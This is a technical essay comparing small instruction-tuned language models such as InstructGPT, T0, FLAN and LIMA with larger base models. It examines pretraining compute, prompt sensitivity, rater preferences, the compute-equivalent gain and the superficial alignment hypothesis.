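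Truthfulness is harder to assess because human and automatic scores differ. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite a popular myth as the answer, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Human judges found that models trained with reinforcement learning gave truthful and informative answers somewhat more often than GPT-3 did, except for the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, which did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. An automatic marker scored that InstructGPT model higher than the same-size GPT-3, at 28.5% against 19.3% with the standard prompt, but Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic scores overstated the gains from their reinforcement learning.

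Raters' preferences can also lead a model away from a plain answer. Asked what happens to a pumpkin hit by a fast cannonball, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict it accurately and listed the factors involved before mentioning a broken pumpkin. The team suspects that contractors rewarded humility, as their instructions encouraged, and that the reward model learned to do the same. GPT-3 did worse, describing the pumpkin as a strong magnet that makes the cannonball bounce off.

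### Imitating ChatGPT

By 2023, several groups had tuned small open models on outputs from OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, and some claimed to have nearly matched it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tuned models the same way to test directly whether tuning can please raters without adding ability.

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" describes tuning GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion. The main tuning set combined about 50,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from chat servers. The amount of tuning data ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts without knowing which was which.

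The workers rated about 70% of the best model's outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better. This includes ties, so the imitation model won less often than that, but the score is still high for a model tuned so cheaply. Adding more imitation data soon stopped raising the ratings. GPT-4's ratings showed the same pattern, with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT.

Tuning on the conversations did not raise the base models' scores on tests of general knowledge, factual recall and programming, and sometimes lowered them. Using a larger base model did raise scores. The Natural Questions results, in percent correct, also cover a second tuning set of 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT generated.

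| Tuning data | LLaMA, 7 billion | LLaMA, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Short factual questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. The workers had been judging something the tests don't measure, which Gudibande and colleagues argue was mostly style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time and the imitation 81%. A second answer from ChatGPT used one 83% of the time. GPT-4 rated 57% of the base model's answers as authoritative in tone, and 98% of the imitation's. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitation both use an opening overview, a list and a summary to explain how one family of reinforcement learning methods improves on another, but ChatGPT's answer is mostly right and the imitation's is entirely wrong.

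The scores on Natural Questions could have fallen without the models forgetting anything, because the test counts only answers that exactly match the expected one. A model that has learned to reply in paragraphs will fail however much it knows. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a clash between conversational tuning data and the tests. The short questions probably raised scores by teaching the models to give brief factual replies, which showed more of what they knew. Six thousand questions can contain few of the test answers, although some overlap is possible because ChatGPT wrote them from ten real items in the same dataset.

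This experiment weakens the premise that small tuned models beat large ones, since raters can score a model as nearly equal to a much better one. But it supports the idea that ability comes from pretraining. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to extract knowledge it already has, and that improving the base model helps far more than adding imitation data. They tested only supervised tuning on ChatGPT's outputs, and note that reinforcement learning might do better.

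Their result doesn't fully apply to InstructGPT. The crowd workers had no special training, and checking a technical answer takes time or expertise. OpenAI trained its contractors, told them to put truth above helpfulness for most tasks, and had them mark invented facts. On tasks where the output should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarising a text, the contractors found invented material in 21% of InstructGPT's outputs and 41% of GPT-3's. A preference for confident prose would not produce that difference. The figures pool all three model sizes, though, so we can't tell from them whether the smallest InstructGPT was more accurate than the largest GPT-3.

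### Following an instruction as an ability

One argument for taking the preference result seriously is that following instructions is itself a useful ability, which accuracy tests barely measure. When a contractor asked for a shopping list from a recipe for stuffed zucchini, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 supplied the next step of the recipe, with an oven temperature and a baking time. InstructGPT began with the same step but then wrote the list, though it invented quantities such as eight zucchini. GPT-3 presumably had the vocabulary to make a list, but its answer was no use to someone who wanted to go shopping. Even Gudibande and colleagues, who are sceptical of imitation, found that their base models often failed to follow instructions, while the tuned ones stayed on task.

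Ouyang and colleagues also measured this responsiveness without relying on raters, by testing for toxic language. They gave the models the opening of a sentence to continue, with an instruction to be polite and respectful, an instruction to be as offensive as possible, or no instruction. An automatic scorer rated the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1.

| Model | Told to be respectful | No instruction | Told to be offensive |
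|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 0.211 | 0.228 | 0.250 |
| InstructGPT, 1.3 billion | 0.179 | 0.228 | 0.263 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 0.233 | 0.231 | 0.285 |
| InstructGPT, 175 billion | 0.196 | 0.234 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction, the four models score almost the same. Changing the instruction moves the larger GPT-3's score by about 0.05, the larger InstructGPT's by 0.20 and the small InstructGPT's by 0.08. By this measure, the small InstructGPT responds to instructions slightly more than a base model over 100 times its size. Tuning barely changed the models' default language but made instructions affect it more. Elicitation would produce this pattern, since the base models could already write both kinds of sentence.

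A model can respond to an instruction and still be unable to carry it out. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested OpenAI's models on removing offensive words from a sentence, a task with a checkable result. At roughly 1.3 billion parameters, InstructGPT succeeded 2.5% of the time and GPT-3 1.1%. At 175 billion, InstructGPT succeeded 35.6% of the time and GPT-3 38.5%. Success on this task depended on size much more than on tuning. The large base model could already do the task about as often as its tuned version, and tuning did not bring out the ability in the small one.

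## What the size comparison holds equal

T0 beat GPT-3 on most of its tests with a sixteenth of the parameters, but the two models differ in more than size and tuning. They have different architectures and were trained on different text and different amounts of it, and the test prompts suited one better than the other. Any of these differences could account for part of T0's lead. The FLAN comparison has the same problem, while the InstructGPT comparison mostly avoids it.

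### Pretraining compute

Pretraining compute is probably a better guide than parameter count to what a model has learned, because it also reflects how much text the model was trained on. GPT-3's pretraining took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations, counting six operations per parameter per token.

T0's base model, T5+LM, has 11 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, including an extra 100 billion for next-token prediction. By the same rule, its pretraining took about 7.3 × 10²² operations, a little under a quarter of GPT-3's total. GPT-3 has about sixteen times as many parameters but took only about four times as many operations, because T5+LM was trained on nearly four times as much text.

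However, the rule overstates T5's training compute. It assumes that every token passes through every parameter, which is true of GPT-3. In T5, the input goes through the encoder and the output through the decoder, so each token uses only about half of the parameters. Brown and colleagues therefore count three operations per parameter per token instead of six, which gives 3.3 × 10²² for T5's first trillion tokens. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) reports 4.05 × 10²², based on Google's own measurements of 512 chips running for 20 days at about 45.6 trillion operations per second each. T5+LM trained on another 100 billion tokens, which adds a tenth to these figures and brings its compute to between a ninth and a seventh of GPT-3's. The compute gap between T0 and GPT-3 is therefore wider than the simple rule suggests, but only about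 half as wide as the parameter counts imply.

The training compute of LaMDA-PT, the base model of FLAN, is harder to determine. Wei and colleagues give the size of its text collection, 2.49 trillion tokens, but other figures show that Google trained on only part of it. By the rule, training on the whole collection would have taken about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, more than six times GPT-3's total. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), which describes the model that Wei and colleagues cite, reports that Google pretrained it on 1,024 chips for 57.7 days. Each chip can do at most 123 trillion operations per second, and the run used 56.5% of that capacity, which comes to about 3.55 × 10²³ operations. At six operations per parameter per token, that would have been enough to train on about 430 billion tokens.

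*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists a LaMDA model of the same size, trained on 674 billion tokens with 5.54 × 10²³ operations. The two papers may describe different training runs. On either figure, FLAN's base model had somewhat more pretraining compute than GPT-3, but far less than six times as much.

| Base model | Parameters | Tokens read | Operations | Compared with GPT-3 |
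|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.14 × 10²³ | 1 |
| LaMDA-PT (FLAN) | 137 billion | 430 to 670 billion | 3.6 to 5.5 × 10²³ | 1.1 to 1.8 |
| T5+LM (T0) | 11 billion | 1.1 trillion | 3.6 to 4.5 × 10²² | a ninth to a seventh |
| GPT-3, small version (InstructGPT) | 1.3 billion | 300 billion | 2.38 × 10²¹ | 1/132 |

FLAN has fewer parameters than GPT-3, but by this measure it is the larger model.

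Compute also doesn't measure what the training text contained. LaMDA's pretraining data included 1.12 billion dialogues with more than 13 billion turns, so the model was trained on many exchanges in which one person answers another. That could have made it easier to tune the model to answer requests. The dialogue data alone did not make LaMDA-PT follow instructions, as its scores before tuning showed.

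### GPT-3 was undertrained for its size

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the best balance comes from increasing parameters and tokens in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.34 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 325 billion tokens. Chinchilla performed better, though training each model took almost the same compute, about 5.5 × 10²³ operations.

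Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, condense the result into a rule of thumb, in which the best number of training tokens is about twice the square root of the number of operations:

tokens ≈ 2 × √operations

This rule gives about 1.1 trillion training tokens for GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ operations. Dividing the operations by six times the number of tokens gives 47 billion parameters. By this rule, OpenAI could have trained a better model with the same compute by making it almost four times smaller and using almost four times as much text. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter, compared with 19 for Chinchilla.

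GPT-3's 175 billion parameters made it look stronger than it was. OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on the same 300 billion tokens, so the largest model got fewer than two tokens per parameter, while the 1.3-billion-parameter version got 227. T5+LM was trained on 100 tokens per parameter. Both small models had learned about as much as could be expected for their size, but the 175-billion-parameter model had not.

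This doesn't make the small GPT-3 a strong model. The rule implies that it was trained on more text than was efficient, and that the same compute would have been better used to train a model of about 4 billion parameters on 98 billion tokens. That compute was less than a hundredth of the large model's. The large model's undertraining makes it less surprising that a small tuned model could compete with it, but can't explain a win across a gap of that size.

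### GPT-3 on ten prompts

GPT-3's zero-shot scores also depend on the prompt, and Brown and colleagues published one prompt per dataset. Sanh and colleagues checked how much this matters by running GPT-3 through OpenAI's commercial interface on RTE, the inference test with two possible answers, using the same ten prompts they had used for T0. One was identical to the published prompt.

With the published prompt, GPT-3 scored 58.8% on RTE, compared with the 63.5% that Brown and colleagues reported. RTE's validation set has 277 questions, so GPT-3 got 13 fewer right in the re-test. With nearly all of the other nine prompts, it scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. The median score across those nine was 52.96%, and the middle half of the scores spanned 1.28 points.

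OpenAI did not say which of its published models the interface provided, and Sanh and colleagues relied on an outside estimate that it was the 175-billion-parameter model. A slightly different version of that model might explain the missing 13 answers, but it is unlikely to explain the results on the other nine prompts.

On these prompts, the untuned T5+LM had a median of 51.8%, about a point below GPT-3, which is 16 times larger. After tuning, T0 had a median of 81.2%. This supports the premise that tuning explains the difference between T0 and GPT-3, because the small model had no visible head start and GPT-3's extra parameters gave it no visible benefit.

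The choice of prompt for GPT-3 also changes what T0's win means. GPT-3 scores 72.9% on RTE with worked examples, so it can do a good deal of the task when the prompt makes clear what to do. T0's lead on RTE is about 28 points when GPT-3 gets an ordinary instruction, 18 points with the published prompt and 8 points with examples. The 28-point gap mostly reflects how poorly a base model handles unfamiliar wording, while the 8-point gap is closer to a difference in the two models' ability to infer what follows from a passage. Even the 8-point gap is an uncertain measure of that difference, because a prompt with examples may not bring out everything GPT-3 can do.

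### The matched comparisons side by side

All three projects reported scores on RTE and on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the best ending for a passage. The table shows the percentage of questions that each base model and its tuned version answered correctly without worked examples.

| Base model and tuned version | Same architecture and pretraining text as GPT-3 | Same prompts before and after | RTE | HellaSwag |
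|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA-PT and FLAN, 137 billion | No | No | 73.3 → 84.1 | 57.0 → 56.4 |
| T5+LM and T0, 11 billion | No | Yes | 51.8 → 81.2 | 27.7 → 33.7 |
| GPT-3 and InstructGPT, 1.3 billion | Yes | Yes | 52.7 → 53.8 | 54.9 → 55.2 |
| GPT-3 and InstructGPT, 175 billion | Yes | Yes | 56.3 → 66.8 | 78.1 → 80.7 |

FLAN's RTE score comes from its best prompt, while its HellaSwag score is an average over prompts. Ouyang and colleagues report that the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scores 56.3% on RTE. This is the third figure for what is supposed to be the same model on the same test, after 63.5% and 58.8%.

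Of the three projects, only InstructGPT shares GPT-3's architecture and pretraining text. The small InstructGPT and the large GPT-3 differ in size and tuning, and probably in nothing else that matters. More parameters should not make GPT-3 worse, so tuning must be why raters preferred the small model's outputs. This is the cleanest evidence that a small tuned model can outperform a much larger untuned one, but it only measures rater preference. On RTE and HellaSwag, the small InstructGPT still scores below the large GPT-3.

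T0's tests have right answers and its tuning data didn't include the tested tasks, but its base model, T5, differs from GPT-3 in almost every respect. Tuning clearly caused the jump from 51.8% to 81.2%, since nothing else changed, but it may not be the only reason T0 beat GPT-3. T5's encoder and gap-filling pretraining may have prepared it for inference better than GPT-3's training did, in which case tuning brought out an advantage that came from pretraining.

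The large InstructGPT gives some support to this possibility. It was tuned from GPT-3 itself and reached only 66.8% on RTE, well below T0. However, its tuning data consisted mostly of ordinary users' requests, which are further from inference than T0's academic tasks are. Tuning GPT-3 on T0's data and testing it and T0 on the same held-out datasets would separate the two explanations. Ouyang and colleagues did tune GPT-3 on data from the T0 project, but they compared it with InstructGPT by asking raters which outputs they preferred.

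### Small and large models from the same family

Comparing a smaller tuned model with a larger untuned one from the same family avoids differences in architecture and pretraining. Davidson and colleagues collect several such comparisons, though they chose the cases to measure the value of different techniques.

On SuperGLUE, a group of reading and inference tests that includes RTE, an untuned GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters did better with one or more worked examples in its prompt than the 175-billion-parameter model did with none. The larger model's score of zero on the WiC test presumably lowered its zero-shot average. Even so, a better prompt was enough for a model 26 times smaller to beat zero-shot GPT-3. This is a problem for the headline counts of FLAN and T0, which both use zero-shot GPT-3 as the comparison.

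Minerva is a clearer case of tuning. Google made it by training its PaLM models further on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers, cleaned in a way that kept the mathematical notation intact. The 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the untuned 540-billion-parameter PaLM on two hard tests, one of competition mathematics and one of university science problems. On easier mathematics and science questions, even the 62-billion-parameter Minerva did slightly worse than the same PaLM model.

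So a tuned model can beat a base model from the same family that is 67 times its size, on questions with right answers. But Minerva trained on the subject of the tests, and its extra training took about a tenth as much compute as PaLM's pretraining, so it may well have learned new mathematics. The same is true of a GPT-Neo model with 125 million parameters, which improved more from training on programming puzzles than from being scaled up to 2.7 billion parameters. These cases show that tuning can outweigh size within the subject of the tuning data. The FLAN and T0 papers made the more interesting claim that tuning can also outweigh size on tasks missing from the data.

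Chung and colleagues' tuned versions of PaLM come closest to testing that claim within one family. They beat the untuned versions at each of three sizes on held-out tasks, which establishes the effect of tuning at a fixed size. The remaining question is whether the small tuned model also beats the large base model on held-out tasks when the large one has good prompts. Several open model families now include base and tuned versions at more than one size, so this would be fairly easy to test.

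### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues propose a way to express the effect of tuning in the same units as size. They call it the compute-equivalent gain, and it takes four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model pretrained with an amount of compute C.
2. Apply the technique, such as instruction tuning, and measure the performance again.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that an untreated model would need to reach the second score.
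4. Divide C′ by C.

If tuning improves a model as much as five times the pretraining would, the gain is 5. Davidson and colleagues worked only from published results. In many cases they could only give a lower bound on the gain, by finding a small enhanced model that beat a larger ordinary one.

The estimates for InstructGPT are more than 3,900 for following instructions, more than 130 on a few language benchmarks, and no gain on many others. The tuning used roughly 0.3% of the pretraining compute.

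The figure of 3,900 comes from the rate at which raters preferred each model's outputs to those of a fixed opponent. Supervised tuning raised this rate above the best prompt's by more than a 30-fold increase in model size did, and reinforcement learning then raised it by more than a 130-fold increase did. Davidson and colleagues multiply 30 by 130, which assumes that the two gains add up without overlap, although they suspect elsewhere in the paper that combined techniques have diminishing returns. There also seems to be an arithmetic error, because a footnote gives the product as 4 × 130 = 520.

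The bigger problem is that InstructGPT was trained to please raters, which is what the rate measures. Davidson and colleagues call the measure overly optimistic for this reason. Taken literally, the figure means that a base model with 1.3 billion parameters would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations of pretraining, 30 times what GPT-3 had, to please raters as much as the tuned one. Even that probably wouldn't work. A much larger base model would still be predicting the next piece of a web page, so it might still answer a request for a story with a list of writing exercises, though a more convincing one.

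Davidson and colleagues make the same general point about the measure, that a high gain can mean either that the technique is very good or that extra pretraining does little for that particular test. The figure of 130 comes from two summarisation tests and TruthfulQA, where the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT scored above the largest GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a larger model may have learned the popular myths better. The small InstructGPT's gain on that test also appeared in the automatic scores but not in the human ones.

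On the InstructGPT paper's tests with right answers, the estimated gain from tuning depends heavily on the test. Davidson and colleagues assume for some of their other estimates that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. On the film review test, going from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters multiplies compute by 132 and adds 30.6 points. Tuning the small model adds 22 points, or 72% of that. Under the linear assumption, tuning is therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by 132 to the power 0.72, which is about 33. The same calculation for other tests gives the following.

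| Test | GPT-3, 1.3 billion | InstructGPT, 1.3 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film review sentiment) | 59.2 | 81.2 | 89.8 | about 33 |
| RTE (inference) | 52.7 | 53.8 | 56.3 | about 4 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 54.9 | 55.2 | 78.1 | about 1.1 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 52.0 | 45.5 | 64.3 | about 0.08 |
| French to English | 30.7 | 25.8 | 38.9 | about 0.05 |

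A gain below 1 means tuning made the model worse, in these cases by as much as removing more than nine-tenths of its pretraining compute would. These numbers are rough, because two points are too few to fit a reliable line, but they still range over a factor of several hundred for the same model and tuning.

The estimated gain from tuning also depends on the size of the model. On RTE, tuning added 10.5 points to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, while 132 times more compute added only 3.6. By this calculation, tuning was equivalent to about 1.5 million times more compute for the large model, against about 4 times for the small one. The larger number is not credible. Davidson and colleagues got a similarly implausible 1.2 million for one of their Minerva estimates and concluded that the straight-line assumption probably fails there.

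Suboptimal pretraining adds a further error, because the measure is supposed to compare models that make the best use of their compute, and the GPT-3 models do not. The largest would have been better with more text and fewer parameters, so it is too easy to match. The smallest would have been better with less text and more parameters, which has the opposite effect. Davidson and colleagues made two estimates of the gain from prompting a model to reason step by step, and found smaller values with newer models than with PaLM, whose largest version was also undertrained.

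The compute-equivalent gain is a reasonable way to show that a little tuning can help as much as a lot of pretraining for a particular purpose. It doesn't measure how much more capable a tuned model is overall, and the estimate of 3,900 is the least suitable for judging that.

### When the abilities arose

If tuning mainly brings out abilities that a base model already has, those abilities can exist well before anyone sees them. The three comparisons would then change estimates of when language models became able to do certain things.

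According to Patterson and colleagues, Google pretrained T5 in September 2019, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020. If T0's ability to judge inferences was already in T5's weights, then a 2019 model could do a task on which GPT-3, trained the following year, did little better than guessing with most prompt wordings. T0's base model was later trained on another 100 billion tokens of next-token prediction, but these made up only a tenth of its training.

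The small InstructGPT suggests an even earlier date. Its base model took about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations to pretrain, almost the same as T5-Large, a smaller member of the T5 family. The 6-billion-parameter reward model used in its tuning started from a base model that took about 1.2 × 10²² operations, less than a third of what the largest T5 took. A laboratory had enough compute for both in 2019. If the 1.3-billion-parameter model needed only tuning to give answers people preferred to GPT-3's, then part of what looked like GPT-3's advance was achievable before GPT-3 existed.

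This argument holds only if tuning added nothing important, which the preference scores can't establish. It also applies only to the abilities that the raters rewarded, such as attempting the request and writing an acceptable short answer. Tuning barely helped the small model on HellaSwag or at removing offensive words from a sentence, and the large untuned GPT-3 stayed far ahead on both. Those abilities came with scale, and InstructGPT provides no evidence that they appeared earlier.

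FLAN's experiment with model size suggests that even the ability to follow instructions appeared later. Tuning harmed performance on held-out tasks at 8 billion parameters and below and helped at 68 billion. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* lists LaMDA models close to these sizes. The one with 8.6 billion parameters took 6.8 × 10²¹ operations to train, and the one with 69 billion took 1.2 × 10²³. If Wei and colleagues used these models, the smaller one had less than a fifth of T5+LM's compute, and the larger one had more than a third of GPT-3's. On this evidence, only models approaching GPT-3's scale had much ability for tuning to bring out, and that ability did not predate GPT-3 by much.

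Comparing models by compute also removes some of the disagreement between FLAN and T0 about small models. The 3-billion-parameter T0 has fewer parameters than FLAN's 8-billion-parameter model, but its base model took about 1.5 times as much compute to pretrain, because it was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens and the LaMDA model on about 130 billion. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM, which benefited from tuning, was trained on 780 billion tokens. These results would fit a threshold in pretraining compute rather than in parameters. But Chung and colleagues found gains in the smallest T5, which took only about 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations to pretrain, so there can't be a simple threshold of either kind.

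For following instructions, the earlier date is better supported, because the harm that tuning did to small models in FLAN did not recur when later teams tuned on more tasks. For accuracy on reading, translation and commonsense, GPT-3 still beat the small models after they were tuned, so its release date remains the best estimate of when the ability appeared. T0's results on inference would move the date back only if T5 already had the ability before tuning.

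Given the same uncertainty, Davidson and colleagues argue that tests of a model's dangerous abilities should use the best tuning and prompting available. They also argue that developers should treat the results as a lower limit, because someone may later find a cheap way to get more out of the same weights. They suggest leaving a margin, so that protective measures start before a model reaches a concerning level.

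## How little tuning is needed

Premise 3 of the argument holds that the tuning was too small to have taught the models the tasks they later did well. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022), which announced InstructGPT, makes this case. It offers as "one way of thinking" about the training that it "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out through prompt engineering alone. Training with human feedback used less than 2% of the compute and data that pretraining did, so OpenAI reasoned that it could teach the model little by comparison.

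### Tuning as a share of pretraining

In the discussion section of the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues report that the 175-billion-parameter model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of compute for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. The two tuning stages together used 1.8% as much compute as pretraining.

Most of this compute probably went into ordinary web text. During reinforcement learning, the team mixed in about two million examples of GPT-3's original kind of training text. If each one filled the model's 2,048-token window, they would have taken about 51 of the 60 petaflop/s-days, counting six operations per parameter per token. That leaves roughly 14 petaflop/s-days of the total for everything else, or 0.4% of pretraining, which is close to the 0.3% that Davidson and colleagues use. The contractors' 12,725 demonstrations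 held at most 26 million tokens, because none could be longer than the window, compared with the 300 billion tokens GPT-3 had trained on.

FLAN's share is smaller still. Wei and colleagues tuned it on 246 million tokens, which is 0.01% of the 2.49 trillion in LaMDA-PT's text collection and about 0.05% of the part that Google seems to have used. Measured in chip-hours, the share is higher, at about 0.3%. The tuning took about 60 hours on 64 chips (128 processor cores), and LaMDA's pretraining took 57.7 days on 1,024 chips.

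T0 is the exception. Sanh and colleagues report that its training run took 27 hours on a machine half the size of the one that pretrained T5 in 528 hours, which comes to about 2.6% of T5's machine time.

| Model | Tuning data | Pretraining data | Share of tokens | Share of compute or machine time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 175 billion | At most 26 million tokens of demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | 300 billion tokens | Under 0.01% for the demonstrations | 1.8% |
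| FLAN | 246 million tokens | 430 to 670 billion tokens | About 0.05% | 0.3% |
| T0 | About 25 billion tokens | 1.1 trillion tokens | 2.3% | 2.6% |

These shares are a weaker argument than they look, because a small fraction of an enormous training run can still be a lot of training. T0's 25 billion tokens are a twelfth of the number used to train GPT-3. InstructGPT's 65 petaflop/s-days are more than twice the 27.5 that OpenAI used for all of the pretraining of the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3. However, each token takes over a hundred times more compute in the larger InstructGPT model, so the same compute covers far less text.

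Pretraining text also covers every subject people write about, so only a small part of GPT-3's 300 billion tokens can have had much to do with judging whether one sentence follows from another. FLAN and T0 were tuned entirely on worked examples of language tasks, some of them closely related to the held-out ones. It would be fairer to compare the tuning data with the part of the pretraining text that bears on the tested task, but none of the three papers estimates the size of that part. OpenAI's 2% does show that most of GPT-3's knowledge can't have come from tuning, though some of its ability on a particular task still could have.

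### A thousand examples

If tuning mostly brings out what is already there, far less of it should be enough. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested this by tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on exactly 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens in all. FLAN had used over 300 times as many. *LIMA* used no reinforcement learning and no reward model.

The team took 400 of the examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. They wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing instruction dataset. They wanted the requests to be as varied as possible and the answers to all be in the same style, that of a helpful assistant. For Stack Exchange, they kept only highly rated answers of moderate length and dropped any written in the first person.

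Crowd workers then compared the model, LIMA, with five others on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback.

The comparison with Alpaca is more informative than any of these because both models were tuned from the same LLaMA base model, so a difference in pretraining can't explain the result. Raters tended to prefer LIMA, which was tuned on a thousand carefully chosen examples, to Alpaca, which was tuned on 52,000 examples of lower quality.

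Zhou and colleagues took these results as strong support for their superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment (training a model to behave as its users want) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If that is right, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a model well.

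Two further experiments fit the hypothesis. The team tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on growing samples of Stack Exchange answers, and a sixteenfold increase in data did not improve ChatGPT's helpfulness scores. Better answers raised the scores by half a point on a six-point scale, and more varied questions apparently helped too. The Flan Collection study found gains from adding tasks, which doesn't contradict this result because each step in that study added new kinds of request, while the extra Stack Exchange data were more of the same.

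The other experiment tested conversation. None of the 1,000 examples had more than one exchange, yet LIMA could hold a conversation to some extent. In ten test conversations, 45.2% of its replies were excellent, but in six of the ten it failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges. The team then tuned the base model again on the same examples plus 30 sample dialogues. The share of excellent replies rose to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Zhou and colleagues see this improvement from 30 examples as a sign that pretraining had already supplied the ability.

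LIMA is stronger evidence about a model's style than about its ability. The study did not include untuned LLaMA among the five models it compared with LIMA, so it doesn't show how much the 1,000 examples improved on the base model with a good prompt. Its evidence comes almost entirely from preference comparisons, which can reward style over accuracy, as the ChatGPT imitations showed. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), a model tuned on LIMA's data got many school mathematics problems wrong but still won more preference comparisons than a model tuned on 1,000 such problems.

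The test also somewhat favoured LIMA. Members of the team wrote most of the test prompts, and Zhou and colleagues admit that these writers had been in contact with those who wrote the training examples. When the team checked 50 responses by hand, 43 of the prompts had a training example in a somewhat similar format. They collected 20 prompts with no such example, and LIMA failed on 20% of these, against 12% of the original 50. This is a small difference on a small sample, so LIMA seems to generalise beyond the formats in its training examples. But the team warns that an unlucky sample during text generation or a hostile prompt often produces a weak answer, which a commercial product would be less likely to give.

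### A short message can teach a new rule

Even if LIMA had shown large gains in accuracy, its small number of training examples would not prove that the ability was already there, because a few examples can teach a model something simple that it has never encountered.

Suppose someone invents a unit of length, the "zorb", such that a length in zorbs is seven times the length in metres, plus three. Ten worked conversions are enough to determine the rule. A model tuned on them might then convert any length correctly, although its pretraining text never mentioned zorbs. It would have learned the arithmetic in pretraining and the rule from the ten examples. Some facts take even less information to teach. If a town elects one of five candidates as mayor, telling the model who won takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, but no amount of prompting could have produced that fact from the base model.

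Zhou and colleagues report that as few as six examples could "make or break" LIMA's ability to write text with a complex structure. That could mean that the examples reminded the model of structures it knew, or that they described a structure simple enough to learn from six examples. A thousand examples could teach many structures that simple, so the small number doesn't settle the question. The conversation result is better evidence, though not for the reason usually given. LIMA gave excellent replies almost half the time before it was tuned on any dialogues, so the ability was already there, and the 30 dialogues made it reliable.

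The human rankings used to train InstructGPT contained little information. A contractor who ranked nine outputs without ties chose one of 362,880 possible orders, which is at most 18.5 bits. All 33,207 rankings together therefore held no more than about 610,000 bits, or 77 kilobytes, roughly the size of a small photograph. The prompts also contained information about what customers wanted, and the reward model's own pretraining helped it interpret the rankings. Still, it seems unlikely that 77 kilobytes of rankings taught GPT-3 to write stories, though they could easily have taught it that people would rather get an answer than a list of exam questions.

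A short tuning set shows that the model already had much of a skill only if describing the task in full to a computer with no language model would take far more text. In that case, the model must have supplied the rest. If a few lines could describe the task completely, the tuning set may have contained the whole skill.

### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a measure in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They define a task T by its possible inputs, its possible outputs, how often each input occurs, and a rule for scoring outputs. For school mathematics, the inputs are word problems, and the rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program's overall score is its average score over the inputs.

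The complexity of the task at performance δ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that scores at least δ:

C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

This program has to be self-contained. A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems would have to understand English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long.

The conditional complexity is the same quantity when the program can also read a model's weights, written θ:

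C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with access to θ) ≥ δ }

The difference is the information that the model contains about the task:

I(T_δ ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

A program doesn't have to use the weights, so access to a model never makes a task more complex, and I is never negative. Any program that does use the weights can include a compressed copy of them instead of being given them. So C(T_δ) is at most C(T_δ | θ) plus the length of the shortest program that prints the weights, plus a small constant, and the information a model contains about a task can't exceed the total information in the model by more than that constant. Complexity also never falls as the target δ rises, because a program that reaches 90% also reaches 80%.

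On this basis, Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the superficial alignment hypothesis as the claim that many tasks of practical interest are complex without the model, but a short program can reach high performance on them with it. They see no principled cutoff for "short" or "high", so they measure the trade-off between program length and performance instead.

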